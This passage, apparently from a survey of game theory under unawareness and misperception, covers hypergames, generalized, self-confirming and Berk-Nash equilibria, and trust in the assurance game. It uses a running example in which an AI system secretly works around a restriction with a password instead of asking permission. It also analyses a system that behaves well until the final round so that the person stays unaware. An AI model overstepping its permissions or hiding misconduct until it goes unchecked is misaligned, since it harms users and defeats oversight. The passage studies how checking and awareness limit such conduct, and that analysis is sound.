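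They prove that every game with awareness has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium. The proof combines all the games in *G* into one ordinary game, which begins with chance selecting one of them. Each pairing of a player with a view becomes a separate player, who receives a payoff only if chance has selected the game that this player believes is being played. The combined game always has a Nash equilibrium, and its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the generalized equilibria of the original.

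Some of these equilibria rest on empty threats. In the game with A and B, A may stop because B would go right, even though B would lose by doing so. In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) exclude such cases by requiring a best response at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. They also consider whether a player could make a threat believable by writing a program to carry it out and then walking away. This doesn't work for a player who may become aware of new moves, because that player can't write the whole program in advance.

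### The delegation example as a game with awareness

The delegation example needs two games. The full game, which is also the modeller's game, contains Ask, Stop and Work around. The reduced game lacks Work around, and it is the game the person believes in. This is the equilibrium:

| Game in which the choice occurs | Player | Game the player believes in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Person | Reduced | Delegate |
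| Full | AI system | Full | Work around |
| Reduced | Person | Reduced | Delegate |
| Reduced | AI system | Reduced | Ask |

The solution starts with the reduced game, because the person's choice can't depend on a move they aren't aware of. As in the level 2 hypergame, the outcome in the modeller's game is Delegate/Work around, while the person expects Delegate/Ask.

The level 1 result comes from adding a third game, in which both sides see everything, and having the system believe that this is the game being played. The mapping can also describe a change of awareness partway through. For example, the person might get an alert when the system uses the password, before it has changed any records. The person's next decision point would then map to a game that includes the workaround, and the person would have a new local strategy for that game.

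Players may also be unsure what others are aware of. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B doesn't know about going left. If B goes left whenever B knows about it, continuing gives A an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*), so A stops if *p* is more than one half, even if B does know about it. By contrast, Feinberg's *Subjective Reasoning* (2004) finds that a little uncertainty about unawareness can lead rational players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where the only Nash equilibrium outcome would otherwise be for both to defect throughout.

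In the delegation example, suppose a share *p* of users have overlooked the workaround, the others see the full game and know *p*, and the system can't tell the two groups apart. The unaware users always delegate. If *p* is one half, aware users can delegate one third of the time, which brings the overall rate to 2/3. The system then asks with probability 2/3, just as it would if everyone were aware. Unaware users have an expected payoff of 8/3 because the aware users' checking protects them.

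This works only while *p* is below 2/3. Above that point, too many users delegate even if every aware user checks, so the system always works around the restriction. The unaware users then get 0.

### Suspecting a move one cannot name

So far, nobody in these games has suspected that they might be missing something, but people often do, especially with unfamiliar technology. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, one side in a war believes that the enemy has a new weapon but can't imagine what it is. That side may then become more willing to make peace.

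Halpern and Rêgo represent this awareness of unawareness with a virtual move, a placeholder in a player's subjective game for something that the player can't describe. The player has to estimate what would happen after the virtual move, and can do so just by assigning payoffs. The virtual move might not correspond to anything real. Games with virtual moves always have a generalized Nash equilibrium.

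They compare the payoffs after a virtual move to the scores that chess programs give positions. Chess players know every legal move but can't follow all the consequences, so in a sense they are unaware of most of the game. A program looks ahead a certain number of moves, then scores the position it has reached instead of playing on to the end.

Suppose the person in the delegation example suspects that the system has another option besides asking and stopping. The person guesses that this option would give the system a payoff of 5 whether or not the person checks, and would give the person 2 if they check and *v* if they delegate.

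| | Ask | Stop | Unnamed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | *v*, 5 |
| **Check** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 5 |

In this subjective game the unnamed move is always best for the system, so the person expects it and compares *v* with 2. An optimist who sets *v* at 3 delegates, the system uses the real workaround, and the person gets 0. A pessimist who sets *v* at 0 checks. If the system accounts for the check, it asks, and the payoffs are 3 and 2. The pessimist is wrong about what the system would gain but still does better than the optimist. If the system chooses as though the person suspects nothing, it works around the restriction and gets caught, and the payoffs are 2 and 0.

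A less suspicious person might assign probability *r* to the unnamed move and 1 − *r* to the system asking. Checking is then better when *r* is above 1/(3 − *v*), provided *v* is below 2. The threshold is one third if *v* is 0, and one tenth if *v* is −7. Someone who fears a disaster should therefore check even if they think it is unlikely.

The theory doesn't give values for *r* or *v*. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, leaves open what probability players should assign to a move they have just become aware of, and assigning one to a move they can't describe is harder. But a suspicious person may be able to investigate before choosing. Heifetz and colleagues model such a player, who knows that investigating may reveal something but can't plan for what it will be. In the delegation example, the person could read the list of the system's permissions.

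### Rationalizability instead of equilibrium

Heifetz and colleagues also use a collection of game trees, but they don't think equilibrium is the right way to solve them. Theorists usually interpret an equilibrium as a pattern that players have settled into through experience, or as an agreement they made beforehand. A player who discovers a new move mid-game has no experience of the game as it now appears, and couldn't have agreed on how to play it.

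They use rationalizability instead. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief in which the other players use only rationalizable strategies. The analyst finds these strategies by repeatedly removing those that are not a best response to any belief about the strategies that remain.

In the delegation example, this removes Check and Stop from the reduced game, which leaves Delegate and Ask. The system in the full game can then count on the person to delegate, so only Work around remains. The prediction is the same as before. But if both sides know the full game, rationalizability removes only Stop, and any combination of the other choices is possible. Equilibrium gives exact probabilities in that case, but they are hard to justify if the two sides have never interacted.

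In games with several moves, Heifetz and colleagues require players to look for a reason behind a surprise. If one player reveals a new option, the other can't plausibly treat this as an accident, and it is evidence about what that player will do next. For instance, a system that mentions the workaround and asks whether to use it may be less likely to use it in secret. How far a person can rely on this depends on whether that system tends to avoid the workarounds it mentions.

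Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, uses an example to argue against equilibrium in games with unawareness. A principal can do a job or delegate it to an agent, who has three possible actions. The principal knows of only two and delegates. The agent then takes the third, which gives the principal 0 and the agent 10. All the solution concepts for unawareness in the literature predict this result, but Schipper argues that it should not count as an equilibrium, because the principal now knows about the third action and would not delegate again.

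Schipper's objection concerns whether a pattern of play can last, whereas Halpern and Rêgo's definition describes what each player does given their view at the time. For a single simultaneous choice, the two approaches are similar. Rêgo and Halpern show that a strategy is rationalizable in an ordinary game essentially when it is part of a generalized Nash equilibrium in some game with awareness built on that ordinary game. *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (Sasaki, 2014) extends rationalizability to hypergames with nested views.

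### Could a Bayesian game do the same job?

One could object that special models of unawareness are unnecessary, because Harsanyi's types can already produce the same behaviour. Halpern and Rêgo's proof supports this objection, since it converts every game with awareness into an ordinary game.

Sasaki and Kijima turn a hypergame into a game with types by adding every missing action to each player's subjective game and, following Harsanyi, assigning a very low payoff to whoever takes it. Each subjective game then becomes a possible type for each player, and a player of a given type is certain that the others have matching types. Their *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (2016) extends the comparison to hypergames with nested views.

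An analyst can model the delegation example with two types of AI system. One has the payoffs in the full table, and the other would lose so much from a workaround that it never tries one. The person is certain that the system is the second, harmless type and therefore delegates. The actual system has the payoffs in the table and knows what the person believes, so it works around the restriction. The choices and payoffs are the same as in the game with awareness, so the sceptic is right about predicting a single interaction like this one.

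The two models differ in what happens after the surprise. In the Bayesian game, the person already has a complete description of a system that gains from workarounds, and only has to accept that they are facing it. A person who had never thought of workarounds has to form a new view of the system, and Sasaki and Kijima note that this view may differ from the one in the Bayesian game. The person might take the workaround for a technical fault, or decide that the system ignores every restriction.

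Heifetz and colleagues add a technical objection that applies when players are unaware of some of their own options. If the analyst joins the separate trees with an initial chance move, a player may be unable to tell two situations apart even though different actions are available in them, which standard games don't allow. The player may also have to switch from certainty about one chance move to certainty about another, although nothing that has happened contradicts the first.

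Halpern and Rêgo's combined game avoids these problems by splitting each player into several. In the delegation example, the player representing the person receives a payoff only if chance selects the reduced game, where the system asks, so that player's payoffs never include the loss from the workaround. An analyst has to return to the modeller's game to find out how much the person lost by being unaware.

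Translating a game with unawareness into a game with types can change which outcomes count as solutions. Feinberg defines an extended Nash equilibrium for games with unawareness and shows that its predictions are narrower than those of the Bayesian equilibria of the translated game. Those Bayesian equilibria correspond to an extended form of rationalizability.

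## What repeated play corrects and what it leaves wrong

Most people who use an AI system use it many times, and experience corrects some of their mistakes about it. Similarly, the couple who went to separate events, each hoping to join the other, would know by the end of the evening that they had guessed wrong. Other mistakes can last indefinitely, either because the person never sees contrary evidence or because their way of thinking rules out the right explanation.

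### Beliefs that experience confirms

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to that player's beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about things the player doesn't observe. Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium". In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine gave it its current name, and Kalai and Lehrer called their version "subjective equilibrium". Schipper cites all three as sources of one notion, a resting point that players can reach by learning from experience.

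What counts as a contradiction depends on the feedback. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes it with a feedback function, which specifies the message a player receives after each combination of actions. Suppose player *i* takes action *a*, believes that the others behave according to β, and actually faces behaviour α. The belief is confirmed if, for every possible message *m*,

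P(*m* | *a*, β) = P(*m* | *a*, α).

In words, the belief predicts each message exactly as often as it really arrives.

Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because feedback never contradicts a correct belief. A self-confirming equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, but it is one if players can see their own payoffs and what they learn about others doesn't depend on their own action. Formenti finds the idea of self-confirming equilibrium in a 1937 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that an equilibrium may exist "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans.

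A strong hypergame Nash equilibrium can also last because everyone does what the others expect. In *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) compare such outcomes to conjectural equilibria. They add that these outcomes would not necessarily break down if the players reasoned at higher levels about what the others believe.

### Each discovery makes a new game

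Self-confirming equilibrium was first defined for players who know all the options and learn by ruling out possibilities they had in mind. A player who is unaware of some options can also become aware of a possibility they had never conceived of, which Schipper calls discovery.

Once the principal in Schipper's example has delegated and seen the agent's third action, the next round is a different game, even though the available actions and the payoffs are unchanged. Schipper calls this new game the discovered version of the old one, and each player starts it aware of everything they discovered in the previous round. In the discovered version, the principal does the job alone. There is nothing left to discover, so the game stays the same from then on.

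Schipper therefore requires that players' awareness also stay constant during play in a self-confirming equilibrium. As in the standard definition, players must choose rationally given their beliefs, and what they observe must fit those beliefs. Some games, including the original one between the principal and the agent, have no such equilibrium.

The discovery process is the sequence of games that results when players keep meeting and each discovery carries over. Schipper proves that it always reaches a self-confirming game, in which play leads to no further discoveries. Players in this model never forget an option, so their awareness can only grow or stay the same. Because a fixed set of possible moves allows only finitely many states of awareness, that growth must eventually stop.

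Where the process stops depends on how people play. Schipper assumes that they choose only rationalizable strategies in each game along the way. The main theorem is that, from any starting game, some such process leads to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies. This is an equilibrium in both what people do and what they are aware of.

The players may still have different views when the process stops. In a second version of the example, the principal also has an action that the agent doesn't know about, which would lead to the best outcome for both. The principal can use it only if the agent first picks a certain option. The agent never does, because the action that hurts the principal looks better to it. The principal discovers the agent's hidden action after one round, but the agent never discovers the principal's. A short conversation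 would solve the problem, since the principal would gain by explaining its hidden action, but the game doesn't allow one.

A player can also reveal an option by using it. Schipper describes two players who want to coordinate but prefer different meeting places. The first player also has an outside option that the second has never thought of, worth 2 to the first and 0 to the second. In a two-round version, the first player takes the outside option in round one, which makes the second aware of it, and turns it down in round two. The second player can then infer that the first expects to get more than 2 by coordinating, and goes to the first player's preferred place.

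According to Schipper, a player's suspicion that something is missing can survive in equilibrium only if the player decides not to investigate it. In one example, two players with identical interests get 4 each if the game ends at once. The second player ends it every time, unaware that continuing can lead to an action by the first that would make both better off. If the second player suspects that there is "something" and values it highly enough, continuing becomes worthwhile, and doing so once reveals the action permanently.

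### The delegation example over many rounds

Now suppose the person repeatedly delegates similar tasks to the AI system. At the start, the person doesn't know about the workaround, and the system chooses as though it knows this. In the first version, after each task, the person receives an account of how the system did it.

In the first round the person delegates and the system works around the restriction, so the person gets 0 and the system gets 4. The password appears in the account, which corrects the person's error, and both sides know the full table from the second round on. If their behaviour then settles, it settles at the mixed equilibrium, where each gets 8/3 per round on average. Including the 0 from the first round, the person averages 2.4 over ten rounds.

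In the second version, the person sees only whether the system finished the task. Suppose also that requests for permission go to a colleague, so the person can't notice when the system doesn't make one. In every round, the person delegates, the system works around the restriction, and the person sees a finished task and concludes that the system asked. The person gets 0 each time but believes they are getting 4. Checking the log would reveal the error, but in the person's subjective game it would only lower their payoff from 4 to 3, so they never check.

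This second version departs from Schipper's theory, which requires each player to know their own payoff at the end of each game. A payoff of 0 would alert the person at once, because no outcome they are aware of gives them 0 when they delegate. Schipper considers the objection that people may learn about an option before they understand what it does to them, as when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without immediately realising that the radiation was harmful. Schipper replies that if the consequences arrive later, the model has left out part of the situation. In the delegation example, the error therefore lasts until the person learns of the harm and can connect it to the system's work. If customers start complaining about lost records a year later, the person may blame something else.

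Learning about the workaround may not be enough to correct the error. Suppose the person reads that AI systems sometimes use it, but thinks their own system asks at least two thirds of the time. With that belief, delegating is still a best response. A finished task looks the same either way, so the person can keep a mistaken estimate forever. The problem is now a false belief about how often the system asks, rather than unawareness of the workaround.

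Occasional checks can reveal a workaround that the person doesn't know about. Suppose a company rule makes the person check one task in ten, chosen at random. Before the person learns of the workaround, the rule seems to waste an average of 0.1 per task. It is too weak to deter the system, whose expected payoff is 3.6 from using the workaround and 2.9 from asking. But it exposes the workaround after ten tasks on average, and the person then sees the full game instead of the small one.

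Schipper also assumes that players consider only the current game and not how a discovery will affect later ones. If the person will find out about any workaround, a system that uses one immediately gets 4 once and then 8/3 per round. By asking, it gets 3 per round for as long as the person remains unaware. A system that took all the rounds into account would therefore ask in every round except the last, when it would work around the restriction. Its perfect record before the final task would not be evidence of how it will behave in that task.

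### Learning with a model that leaves out the truth

In the examples so far, better feedback would correct the error. It doesn't when every explanation a person considers is wrong. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study players who learn from experience by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, but whose initial set of models may not include the true one. Economists call a set that leaves out the true model misspecified.

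In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and the beliefs give positive probability only to the models that fit the player's experience best. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Leaving out private signals, which the full definition includes, player *i* compares the models by

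*K<sub>i</sub>*(σ, θ) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *Q*<sub>σ</sub>(*y* | *x*) ln [*Q*<sub>σ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

Here σ is everyone's actual behaviour, and σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how often player *i* takes action *x*. *Q*<sub>σ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the true probability that the player sees result *y* after taking that action, and *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability according to model θ. *K* is zero if the model correctly predicts the results of every action the player takes, and it rises as the predictions get worse. Actions the player never takes have no weight in *K*, so experience does not restrict what the player believes about them.

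This measure follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a player has two models, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>. After *t* rounds, the odds of θ<sub>2</sub> against θ<sub>1</sub> are roughly the starting odds multiplied by

exp(−*t* [*K*(σ, θ<sub>2</sub>) − *K*(σ, θ<sub>1</sub>)]).

If θ<sub>1</sub> has the smaller divergence, this factor shrinks towards zero, and the player becomes almost certain of θ<sub>1</sub>, even if θ<sub>1</sub> is false.

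Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, although it may involve mixed strategies. If a player's set of models includes the truth, the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the player's experience also singles out one prediction for every action, including the ones not taken, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if players learn in this way and their behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle.

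In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and so criticises too much, including some students who did better than average. Observing more students wouldn't correct this error and would make the instructor more confident in it.

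A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who believes it is constant. If the worker thinks of tax as a fixed percentage of all income, they mistake the average rate for the rate on the next dollar and work more than is best for them. If they instead fit a straight line relating tax to income, and the line need not start at zero, its slope equals the expected rate on the next dollar at their usual income. They are still wrong about the tax schedule but choose the right amount of work.

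### An AI system that copies the person's last move

The next example applies the same rule for beliefs to cooperation. A person and an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma many times, with the payoffs from the arms race (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The AI system copies whatever the person did in the previous round. The person thinks the system cooperates with some fixed probability *q* whatever the person does, and uses experience only to estimate *q*.

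In this view, cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1. Defecting is better by *q* + 1 for every value of *q*, so the person defects. The system copies the defection, and both get 1 per round. If the person cooperated every time, both would get 3 from the second round on.

Suppose first that the person always defects. The system then always defects too, and the estimate *q* = 0 fits the data perfectly. This pattern is self-confirming because the person is wrong only about how the system would respond to cooperation, which they never see.

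Now suppose that the person cooperates by accident in one round out of ten. Each accident leads the system to cooperate in the next round, so the evidence of copying is there for anyone who compares consecutive rounds. But the person's set of models has no place for it. If we pair each of the person's moves with the system's next move, the divergence is

*K*(*q*) = −0.1 ln *q* − 0.9 ln(1 − *q*).

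This is lowest at *q* = 0.1, where it is about 0.33. It never reaches zero, because no fixed probability can describe a system that always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. After only 20 rounds, the evidence typically favours *q* = 0.1 over *q* = 0.5 by more than 1,500 to 1. The person now thinks that cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting 1.4. Given their own rate of accidents, they would expect an average payoff of 1.29. They get exactly that, so the totals show no sign of a mistake.

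More experimentation makes the person's conclusion worse. If they cooperate at random half the time, so does the system, and their estimate of *q* rises to 0.5. Defecting then seems to be worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. The gap has grown from 1.1 to 1.5, so exploiting the system becomes more tempting as the person sees it cooperate more.

Solving the problem would take a slightly richer model and some concern for the next round. Suppose the person estimated separately how likely the system is to cooperate after they cooperate and after they defect. They would soon learn from the accidents that the first probability is 1 and the second is 0. They would also have to care about the next round, because switching from defection to steady cooperation gives them 0 instead of 1 in the first round, and then 3 instead of 1 in each later one.

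Players in Esponda and Pouzo's theory believe that their environment doesn't change, and the theory leaves out how a player's actions affect what others do later. A system that copies the player's moves breaks both assumptions, so their theorem about where learning leads doesn't apply to the illustration, which uses only their rule for beliefs. The illustration also can't show how often people really think of AI systems in terms of fixed probabilities. Only experiments can show that.

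### Players who suspect their own models

Players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium may have only false models, but they never consider this possibility. Formenti studies players who do. They treat their models as approximations, and they are cautious about actions that would turn out badly if a model were somewhat wrong. Such a player gives action *a* under model *q* the value

min<sub>*p*</sub> [*U*(*a*, *p*) + *c*(*p*, *q*)].

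In this formula, *p* ranges over every way the others might behave, *U* is the expected payoff, and *c* is a penalty for departing from the model *q*, which is zero at *p* = *q* and positive everywhere else. If the penalty is small, the player takes even distant alternatives seriously. A player with several models then combines the values from each, for example by using the lowest.

An outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification if each player's actions are best by this measure and feedback confirms all of that player's models. The second condition is stricter than the one in Berk-Nash equilibrium, where the best-fitting model may still make wrong predictions. If someone accidentally cooperated with the copying system one time in ten, *q* = 0.1 would fail the second condition if they recorded the order of the moves, but would meet it if they knew only how often the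 system had cooperated.

This matches a general result in the thesis. If a pattern of behaviour is stable in Formenti's sense when players get detailed feedback, it is also stable when they get less, though less feedback can make other patterns stable too. The players in these games know all the available actions, so the result doesn't cover cases where players discover new ones.

Caution can prevent cooperation even when nobody is mistaken. In one of Formenti's games, the first player can take a risk or play safe. If the first player takes the risk, both get 1 if the second plays along and 0 if not. Playing safe gives the first player ½ whatever the second does. Suppose that the second player always plays along and the first player knows this from full feedback. The first player still considers alternatives in which the second plays along with probability *p*, and values the risk at the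 minimum of *p* + λ(1 − *p*)², where the second term is a penalty on alternatives that differ from what the feedback showed. If λ is 1, the minimum is ¾ and the first player takes the risk. If λ is less than ½, the minimum is λ, at *p* = 0, so the first player plays safe, although both would have got 1 from the risk.

In the delegation example, the same attitude helps the person. This calculation leaves out Stop, which the system never chooses, and assumes that both sides see everything afterwards. The true probability that the system asks is *q*, and the person's penalty for considering a different probability *p* is 6(*p* − *q*)². For values of *q* near the equilibrium, delegating is then worth 4*q* − 2/3 to the person, and checking is worth 2 + *q* − 1/24. The attitude lowers the value of delegating more than the value of checking because the payoff from delegating depends more on what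 the system does. The two are worth the same when *q* is 7/8.

If the system maximises its expected payoff, there is an equilibrium in which the person delegates with probability 2/3, as before, but the system asks with probability 7/8 instead of 2/3. The person's real average payoff rises from 2.67 to about 3.29, while the system's stays at 2.67. If the system asked less often, the person would always check, and the system would then do better by asking.

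Formenti's thesis defines the resting point and proves that one exists under certain conditions on the penalty, but it does not model how people would come to behave this way or show whether learning leads there. It also covers only games in which each side acts once per round, so it does not yet apply to a long task in which a person and an AI system respond to each other.

### Which notion fits which situation

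Several of these notions can apply to the same payoff table and give different answers, as the delegation example shows. An analyst has to choose among them by asking how often the parties meet, whether anyone suspects that the parties perceive different games, and what each side sees.

| Notion | One-shot or repeated play | Are differences suspected? | What the parties observe |
|---|---|---|---|
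| Nash equilibrium | Either | There are none, because everyone sees the same game | In repeated play, enough to correct wrong expectations |
| Equilibrium with Harsanyi's types | Usually one-shot | Yes, but everyone knows the list of possible types | Their own type, before they choose |
| Weak hypergame Nash equilibrium | One-shot | Not at level 1; by at least one party at higher levels | Nothing before they choose, and the result may surprise them |
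| Strong hypergame Nash equilibrium | Either | Not necessarily | The actions they expected |
| Sequential stability in a hypergame | One conflict in which the other side can respond | Depends on the level | Moves away from an outcome, in time to respond |
| Generalized Nash equilibrium | One-shot, possibly with several moves | By parties who are aware of more than others, or who suspect a move they can't name | Earlier moves, which may reveal new options |
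| Self-confirming or subjective equilibrium | Repeated | Not necessarily | Feedback that fits their beliefs but may be incomplete |
| Schipper's equilibrium after discovery | Repeated | Possibly, by a party who knows that another is unaware of something | Their own payoffs, and no new options |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Repeated | No one doubts their own set of models | Feedback that may contradict every model they have |
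| Formenti's equilibrium under misspecification | Repeated | Yes, each party may doubt its own models | Feedback that fits each of their models |

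## When a wrong picture helps cooperation and when it harms it

In the delegation example, the payoffs depend heavily on who is aware of the workaround.

| Who is aware of the workaround | Person's payoff | AI system's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 | 3 |
| Only the AI system, which treats the person as unaware | 0 | 4 |
| Both sides | 8/3 | 8/3 |

Both sides do better if neither has thought of the workaround than if both have, because a system that knows about the workaround has an incentive to use it, and a person who knows this has to check some of the time. Someone deciding alone can't lose from having an extra option, because they can ignore it. In a game, an extra option can hurt a player because others respond to the possibility that the player will use it.

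The person is in real danger only when the system knows about the workaround and they don't, in which case they get nothing. If the person knows about the workaround and also knows that the system doesn't, the person delegates, the system asks, and the payoffs are again 4 and 3, so the system's ignorance does no harm. If the person instead wrongly assumes that the system sees the full table, they check one third of the time, and the payoffs fall to 11/3 and 8/3.

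Von Thadden and Zhao's *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (2012) studies employment contracts in which the worker may be unaware that effort is a choice. The employer can't observe effort, so an aware worker needs pay that depends on results, and the employer has to compensate them for the risk. An unaware worker works at a habitual level for a fixed wage. The employer earns more by leaving this worker unaware, unless the habitual level is much too low or much too high. If the employer pays either kind of worker just enough to accept the job, the unaware worker is no worse off.

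In Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (2024), the delegating party is the unaware one. Suppose a company approves a list of products for its purchasing manager to choose from, and the manager prefers more expensive products than the company does. The manager can gain by hiding moderately expensive products from the company. The company then has to choose between a list that is too restrictive and one that includes something it would otherwise have ruled out. Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors on the products their advisers had offered. Less knowledgeable investors reported shorter menus with products that seemed more extreme.

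In one model of a company and a manager, limited awareness can benefit both sides if the manager may propose further products after seeing what a task requires. A company that doesn't know what else the manager could have proposed infers less from each proposal, so it accepts more of them.

Shared ignorance can also end if the system finds the workaround by itself. Suppose a developer knows about the workaround and is deciding whether to tell both the person and the system. If the developer stays silent, the system finds it anyway with probability *d* and treats the person as unaware. Silence gives the person 4(1 − *d*) on average, and telling both gives each of them 8/3, so silence is better for the person only if *d* is below one third. The system gets 3 + *d* on average from silence, which is always more than 8/3.

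### When misreading the other side changes nothing

Historians and political scientists have blamed many wars on misunderstanding, but Stein (1990) points out in *Why Nations Cooperate* that nobody credits it with producing cooperation. The book expands an argument Stein first published in 1982 about one party misreading another's preferences. Each party can cooperate or defect, and defecting in a crisis means standing firm.

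Stein argues that a misreading affects the outcome only if it changes what someone does. It can't do so if the parties' choices don't affect each other. A misreading also can't occur in a game of pure conflict that the parties recognise as one, because each can work out the other's ranking of outcomes by reversing its own.

A misreading can't change the choice of a party with a dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, Nation A arms whatever it believes about B. If A wrongly expects B to disarm, it will be surprised when B arms, but it would have armed anyway. Surprise is therefore poor evidence that a misreading caused a conflict. Stein also distinguishes misreading from miscalculation, because a state that loses a war it had a reasonable chance of winning may have understood its opponent correctly.

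This leaves parties whose best choice depends on what the other does. Stein calls a party a reciprocator if it wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. An opportunist does the reverse, as each nation does in chicken. Misreading leads to avoidable conflict in only a few cases:

- A reciprocator believes that another reciprocator is bound to defect, so it defects and the other responds in kind.
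- An opportunist believes that a reciprocator will cooperate no matter what. It tries to take advantage and meets resistance.
- An opportunist doesn't realise that the other side is bound to defect, and holds out for a concession that never comes. Stein blames this conflict partly on the opportunist's stubbornness.
- Only one side has a dominant strategy, and each thinks the other is like itself. The side with the dominant strategy sees no reason to signal its plans, and the other may try to get its way by acting first.

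In the first three cases, the misread party has no reason to hide its preferences. An honest signal could prevent the conflict if the other side believed it.

Misreading can also prevent conflict. In chicken, the mixed equilibrium gives each nation 5/3 on average, with a 4/9 chance that both arm. If B wrongly thinks A is certain to arm, B disarms and there is no war, but if A arms, A gets 5 and B gets only 1. If both nations make this mistake, both disarm and get 3.

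Stein goes too far in concluding that mutual misreading helps coordination whenever neither side has a dominant strategy and each thinks the other has one. The conclusion holds for the two nations in chicken, but two reciprocators who each think the other is bound to defect will both defect, as Stein's first case implies.

Stein also applies the argument to nine games that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used to describe historical crises, and finds that misreading an adversary in these games does not turn a crisis into war. But the nine don't include a game between two reciprocators, where false suspicion does the most damage. The result therefore depends on whether the list is complete.

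Other writers see more ways for errors to cause wars. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) includes misjudged capabilities and mistakes about third states, which can lead to overconfidence or a failure to prepare. Jervis (1988) describes leaders who come to see war as inevitable and so think only striking first can limit the damage. *Crisis Initiation and Misperception* (1995) finds that errors nearly always hurt "softline" states that start a crisis, but can also stop a state from starting one, which spares the intended target.

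Unawareness is another exception. In the delegation example, delegating is the person's dominant strategy only because their table omits the workaround. A dominant strategy protects a party that misreads the other's preferences only if it is still dominant when the table includes every option.

The order of moves matters too. Someone who has already seen what the other side did can respond without knowing its preferences. For example, a person who reads the log before accepting a piece of work doesn't need to know what the AI system prefers, unless their choice depends on what the system will do next.

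### Trust and distrust between willing partners

Two reciprocators play an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 2/3. The threshold is above one half because A loses 2 by cooperating when B defects, but only 1 by defecting when B cooperates.

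Suppose A and B would both cooperate if they trusted each other, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will. Both defect, so each gets 2 instead of 4 because of mistaken distrust. Now suppose A is sure that B will cooperate, but B has other preferences and always defects. A cooperates and gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by defecting.

These errors differ in how long they last. If B's action is visible, A discovers after one round that its trust was misplaced, so A loses only 2 over ten rounds. Two parties who distrust each other see the defection they expected in every round, so their distrust continues and each loses 20. Misplaced trust could be the more harmful error if a single betrayal did lasting damage, for example by destroying customer records that nobody could restore.

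Distrust on one side is enough to prevent cooperation. If only A is suspicious and B doesn't realise it, A gets 3 and B gets 0, so most of the loss falls on B, who was willing to cooperate. If B does realise it, B defects too and both get 2. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model these doubts by supposing each party may be a "bad type" who always defects. With the payoffs above, cooperation is an equilibrium only if each party thinks the chance that the other is a bad type is at most one third. In their model the doubts are common knowledge and may be accurate, but the same calculation applies if they are exaggerated.

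Moving in turn can reduce the trust required. Suppose B sees A's action first and, if willing to cooperate, copies it. A now expects 4*p* from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so *p* only needs to be above 1/2. But if B mistakes cooperation for defection with probability π, cooperating is worth 4*p*(1 − π). When π is 10%, A needs *p* to be above about 0.56. When π is above 25%, A needs more trust than if they moved at the same time.

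Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" only for errors about what someone did. They show that, over many rounds, two willing parties learn to cooperate if both know when such an error has occurred. If only the observer knows what they thought they saw, the parties can get stuck in permanent conflict, because a party that sees a defection can't tell whether its partner is hostile or has misread an earlier act and is reacting to it. The probability of permanent conflict can be substantial even when misreadings are very rare.

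### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

According to the standard argument, players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times should never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because the other player has no later round in which to respond. Nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. In experiments, people often cooperate for a while anyway.

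*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this by assuming that B thinks there is a small probability δ that A can play only Tit-for-Tat (cooperating first and then copying B's previous move). Otherwise, A is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff.

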